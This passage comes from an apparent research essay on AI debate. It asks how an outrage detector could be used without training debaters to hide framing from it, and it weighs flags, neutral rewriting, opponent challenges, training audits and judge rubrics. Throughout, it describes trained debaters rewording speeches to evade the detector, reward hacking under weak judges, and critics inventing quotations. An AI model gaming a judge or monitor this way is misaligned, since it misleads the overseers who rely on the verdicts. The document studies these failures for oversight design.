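A developer can replace the assumed figures with measured ones before training. Writers would produce plain, outraged and administrative versions of one speech for each of 100 or more debates. The opponent would answer whichever version it faced, and the developer would record the judge's votes and the detector scores. If the administrative version won no more votes than the plain one, training would be unlikely to favor it.

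This test can't show which wording a debater would discover for itself. For that, researchers would have to train copies of the same debater under different conditions:

- no penalty;
- a penalty based on the detector score, with λ = 0.2;
- a penalty of the same average size based on scores shuffled among speeches, to show whether noise in the reward is enough to change the debater's behavior.

The questions need correct answers so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes. For example, they could write a charter for a fictional hospital that specifies how the board must rank outcomes, along with records of what each option would achieve. The option that sounds shameful should be correct about half the time. Otherwise, the judge could do well by always rejecting it or always accepting it.

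After training, people who don't know which condition a speech came from would answer three questions about it. Does it exempt a value from comparison? Does it treat people who weigh that value as unfit to be heard? Does it urge the judge to stop comparing? Other people would rate the speech's tone. Coders might guess the condition from the tone, so the researchers should mix in calm and angry speeches from other sources. Each speech also needs several coders, since people often disagree about rhetoric.

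The coders should have the charter at hand. A speaker who correctly says that the charter forbids an option is giving the judge a reason, so the researchers should count such speeches separately.

| Detector score | Framing found by people | Judge's errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Fall | The penalty works as intended |
| Falls | Stays the same | Stay the same | The debater has reworded the framing |
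| Falls | Stays the same | Rise | The reworded framing is harder for the judge to notice |
| Falls | Falls | Rise | The penalty has also removed useful reasons |

The researchers would need about 290 speeches per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in framing from 30% of speeches to 20%. They would need about 1,250 debates per condition to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the judge's error rate from 30% to 25%. These figures are for independent speeches and debates, but speeches by one trained debater tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would need several separate training runs per condition and more speeches in total.

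Training should continue well after the detector score stops falling, because a debater may drop outrage language early and only later learn calm wording that wins back the lost votes.

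## Uses of a detector other than a penalty

A developer who distrusts the penalty can still use the detector in designs that subtract nothing from a debater's reward.

| Design | What goes in | What the judge sees | Tested in AI debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Each speech, with detector scores for its passages | The original speech with suspect passages marked | No, only a proposal |
| Neutral rewriting | Both speeches | Plain-language versions of both | No, only a proposal |
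| Challenge by the opponent | A passage the opponent picks, perhaps with the detector's help | The passage, the challenge and the author's restatement | Partly: researchers have tested critics, but not forced restatements |
| Audit only | A sample of speeches from training | The original speeches, without scores | Partly: researchers have monitored training with correct answers, but not with detector scores |

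### Flags for the judge

If the detector only flags words for the judge, a false positive doesn't automatically hurt the debater. When it flags "disgrace" in a speech that only quotes the opponent, the judge can see the quotation and ignore the flag. But a flag is still in effect a penalty whose size the judge sets, because debaters gain by rewording their speeches to avoid flags if judges vote against flagged speeches. If judges ignore the flags, they have no effect.

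Evidence from other settings suggests that warnings change what people think of a speaker more than what they conclude. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how right they believed they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Flags might work better in a debate than this banner did, because a judge has less personal stake in the answer and a flag points to a particular passage.

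In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, people who identified the side using a tactic chose that side less often. This seems more encouraging, but participants answered the questions about tactics after voting, so some may have noticed tactics mainly on the side they had already rejected.

The nearest equivalent for AI judges is an instruction to be careful. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer with an explanation. When the explanation was persuasive, telling ten of the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by a relative 25%. The change ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of 1 point for another.

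Flags are also useful only if the detector is accurate. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences containing any of 23 persuasion techniques. Its classifier's F1, averaged over the techniques and nine languages, was only 0.24. Readers may also forget which passages were flagged. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of participants noticed warning labels on headlines, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that carried them. Forgetting should matter less when there are only two short speeches to read.

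An outrage detector would not flag the administrative hospital speech. A flag on the opponent's speech might even make the administrative one look more trustworthy.

### Rewriting both speeches in neutral language

If the judge only reads plain-language versions, outrage cannot win votes directly, and a debater gains nothing by lowering its detector score. A rewriter that rewrites everything doesn't need a detector. The outraged hospital speech would become something like "The board should not consider moving the money", and the judge would quickly see that it gives no reason.

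Automatic rewriting of this kind began with encyclopedia text. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) introduced a collection of biased and neutral text based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. One system estimates how likely each word is to be subjective, and a second component uses these estimates to edit the sentence. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives the example of changing "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician". The edited version keeps the insult but no longer implies that it is true.

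A stricter editor could remove part of the argument. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) instructs language models to avoid "subjective and judgmental language". That suits an encyclopedia, but a debate judge needs to hear judgments such as the claim that breaking a promise would wrong the patient.

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, measured this tradeoff. They trained a small language model to rewrite heated online arguments, with the reward

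r = α × similarity to the original + (1 − α) × appropriateness

where α sets the balance and classifiers supply both scores. People then rated how well each rewrite preserved the meaning.

| What the reward favored | Rewrites that a classifier accepted as appropriate | Meaning preserved (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 96% | 2.65 |
| Mostly appropriateness | 93% | 2.96 |
| Both equally | 83% | 3.38 |
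| Mostly similarity | 37% | 4.75 |
| Rewrites by people | 77% | 3.48 |

People who compared rewrites for overall quality most often ranked the appropriateness-only version first, although it preserved the least meaning, so readers' approval is a poor test of whether a rewriter treats debaters fairly. A few annotators also noticed that some rewrites reversed or neutralized the author's position, sometimes by changing "not" to "is" or adding counterarguments. Today's models would probably preserve more of the meaning, but even one reversed sentence could decide a debate for the wrong side.

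Light editing may not affect human judges. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports a study in which 176 American Republicans read opinion headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC. An AI model had replaced charged words in some headlines with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". This made no detectable difference to how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or to readers' openness to the author's view. Six AI models simulating the same readers all responded to the change, so a developer who tested a rewriter only on simulated people would overestimate its effect on real readers.

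A second study went further and did raise conservatives' trust and openness, but its rewrites changed how the claims were presented. For example, a policy described as "a license to discriminate" became one "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turns the author's accusation into a report of someone's opinion.

Removing rhetoric may also do little to help an AI judge. In the image experiment, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive explanations lowered it by 12.5. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect. The judges were shown no opposing argument, and the techniques were not chosen for outrage, but the result suggests that calm and plausible support for a wrong answer can mislead a judge by itself.

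Removing formatting is a safer kind of rewriting because a program can do it without touching the words. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bold type. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Stripping bold type and capital letters would remove one of the habits that critics showed in the mathematics experiments.

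The administrative speech would pass through any of these rewriters almost unchanged, because it is already in neutral language.

### Letting the opponent challenge a passage

In this design, the opponent quotes a passage, and the debater who wrote it has to restate it as a claim with reasons. If the opponent challenges an honest speaker's mention of the promise, the speaker loses only the words needed to explain it. The opponent can also challenge calm wording that no detector flags.

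The best evidence about such challenges comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a model answered a programming or logic problem, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares this with consultancy, which had no critic. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

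| Debater and judge | Change in macro F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

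*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives examples of how a judge checked programs. One program had to decide whether the subtree sizes of a tree with n nodes could add up to s. It ruled out only values of s below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic supplied the counterexample n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum sum is 5, the judge worked through it and rejected the program. In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed at n = 0, but the judge mistakenly thought the program contained a special case and dismissed the objection.

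A good challenge to the administrative speech would be similarly specific: "Which rule takes this treatment out of the discretionary budget?" The author has to cite a rule the judge can look up or admit there is none. A challenge to "a responsible board would not review options" may only produce another assertion. A better question would be what the vaccinations would achieve and why the board should ignore that.

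We don't know whether the critic's advantage carries over to such questions, because Elasky and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers. Their critic was also free to agree, whereas an opponent in an ordinary debate is rewarded for objecting. Such an opponent could challenge every moral sentence to use up the other side's words. Allowing only one challenge per speech would limit this. Critics trained on mathematics sometimes invented quotations, so a program could check that the quoted passage exists.

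The restatement may matter less than the challenge. Removing all speeches after the critic's first one left the judges' accuracy about the same. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an extra reply from the solver offset the faster reward hacking that came with a weaker judge. Replies may therefore be more useful during training than these one-off verdicts suggest.

### Using scores only to audit training

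A developer can also use the scores only for audits and keep them out of the debate itself. The debater then gains nothing by lowering them, so if outrage wins votes, it is more likely to remain in a form the detector can find. But an audit doesn't stop outrage from swaying the judge.

In the mathematics experiments, the researchers kept correct answers out of the reward and used them to track the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This correlation remained stable for much longer with a critic than without one.

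The hospital question has no correct answer to track, and a rising detector score doesn't prove that the judge is making mistakes. It is more informative to measure how many extra votes go with each unit increase in the score, comparing speeches by the same debater in the same situation. This slope equals the smallest penalty weight that would deter the outraged speech (about 0.133 in the earlier example), so an audit can also show whether a penalty is worth its side effects. The estimate would be misleading if the angrier speeches also made better or worse arguments.

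If the developer acts on the audit, some of the pressure toward low scores returns. A developer who discards every training run with a high score is selecting debaters for low scores, though much more weakly than a penalty would. It would be safer to change the judge or the rules and keep a second detector in reserve.

An audit based on outrage scores would still miss the administrative speech. Human readers would have to look at low-scoring speeches too, especially those that won by a wide margin.

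### A rubric that asks for the comparison

What is wrong with the administrative speech is something it leaves out, so a design can catch it only by asking whether anyone made the comparison. Before voting, the judge could answer three questions:

- What would happen to the patient and to the children under each option, according to the debaters?
- If a speaker refuses to compare the options, what reason does the speaker give?
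- Is that reason about the options, or only about the kind of person who would compare them?

No published experiment appears to have tested such a rubric in AI debate. Liu and colleagues propose a similar checklist, on which judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote, but did not test it.

Soumik tested a general rubric for AI judges outside debate. The judge scored two answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, reasoned step by step, and repeated this with the answers in reverse order. Agreement with people's preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for the other models. Step-by-step reasoning alone gained 7.3 points for Claude, so the rubric doesn't explain all of the improvement. Agreement with people is also a doubtful goal if outrage sways them.

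To see what the rubric would demand, consider a speaker who believes that the hospital may not trade this promise for other benefits:

> The hospital promised to continue this patient's treatment, and she turned down a place elsewhere because of that promise. Finding a better use for the money does not release the hospital from it, no matter how many vaccinations the money would buy.

| Speech | States both options' consequences? | Reason for refusing to compare |
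|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | It does not refuse |
| Outraged | No | People who compare have no conscience |
| Administrative | No | The treatment is outside the discretionary budget |
| Promise | No | The patient relied on a promise |

A judge who required every speaker to state both consequences would mark down the promise speech along with the outraged one. That would be unfair, because the promise speech argues that the number of vaccinations does not settle the matter. Requiring its speaker to set out the benefits of breaking the promise assumes those benefits count. Similarly, someone who opposes selling votes should not have to estimate the profits first.

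The rubric can avoid part of this problem by applying the question about consequences to the debate as a whole. The opponent can then describe what the vaccinations would prevent, and the speaker defending the promise only has to explain why that should not decide the issue. A principle should count as a reason, but the opponent should be able to ask how far it extends, such as whether the hospital would have to keep the promise if a hundred people would die as a result.

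Even this asks too much of a speaker who treats the principle as basic. Someone who says that people are not property may have no deeper reason to give, and the judge should not treat that as evasion.

The administrative speech gives a reason, so the rubric alone would not defeat it. The judge still has to check page two of the budget, which the opponent cited. The rubric shows the judge that this reason is the speech's only support for refusing to compare.

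Debaters would learn to satisfy the rubric too. One might add "Some children may fall ill" and otherwise argue as before. The judge would at least have heard about the children, which a lower outrage score doesn't guarantee. But if the developer turned the answers into points and added them to the reward, such token sentences would increase the debater's reward even when they persuaded nobody.

People may be better at applying the rubric than weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% afterwards, while no way of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. A developer could test the rubric on the fictional hospital charter by giving the rubric to half of the judges and checking how their errors differ from those of the other half. Some of the charters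 should forbid the comparison, to show whether the rubric makes judges reject a correct refusal.
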